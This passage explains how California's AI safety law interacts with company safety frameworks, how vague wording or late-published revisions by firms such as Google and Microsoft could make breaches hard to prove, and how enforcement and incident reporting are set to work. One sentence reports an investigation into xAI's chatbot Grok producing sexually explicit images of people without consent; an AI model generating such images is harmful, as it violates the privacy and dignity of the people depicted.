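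The law makes a clear promise more valuable to the public but riskier for the company. If Google had promised unconditionally to stop, a prosecutor could ask whether it had stopped. A breach is much harder to prove when a plan "may involve" stopping, or when unnamed reviewers must find a risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Companies therefore have a reason to write vaguely, although Google softened its wording on holds in February 2025, before the law was passed.

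A company can also loosen a rule to avoid breaking it. Microsoft promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, so it could adopt a looser rule, launch a model under it and publish the new text weeks later. Nothing suggests that Microsoft has done this. Publishing every revision before it takes effect would prevent it.

California has shown some interest in enforcement. In February 2026 Reuters reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI oversight and accountability programme, according to the blog The Criterion AI. In the same interview, Bonta confirmed that his office was investigating xAI over sexually explicit images that its chatbot Grok made of people without their consent. That is separate from whether a company followed its safety framework before a launch.

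California's first annual reports under the law are due from January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The state's Office of Emergency Services will report on critical safety incidents only in anonymised and aggregated form, so readers may learn how many occurred but not which company's model was involved.
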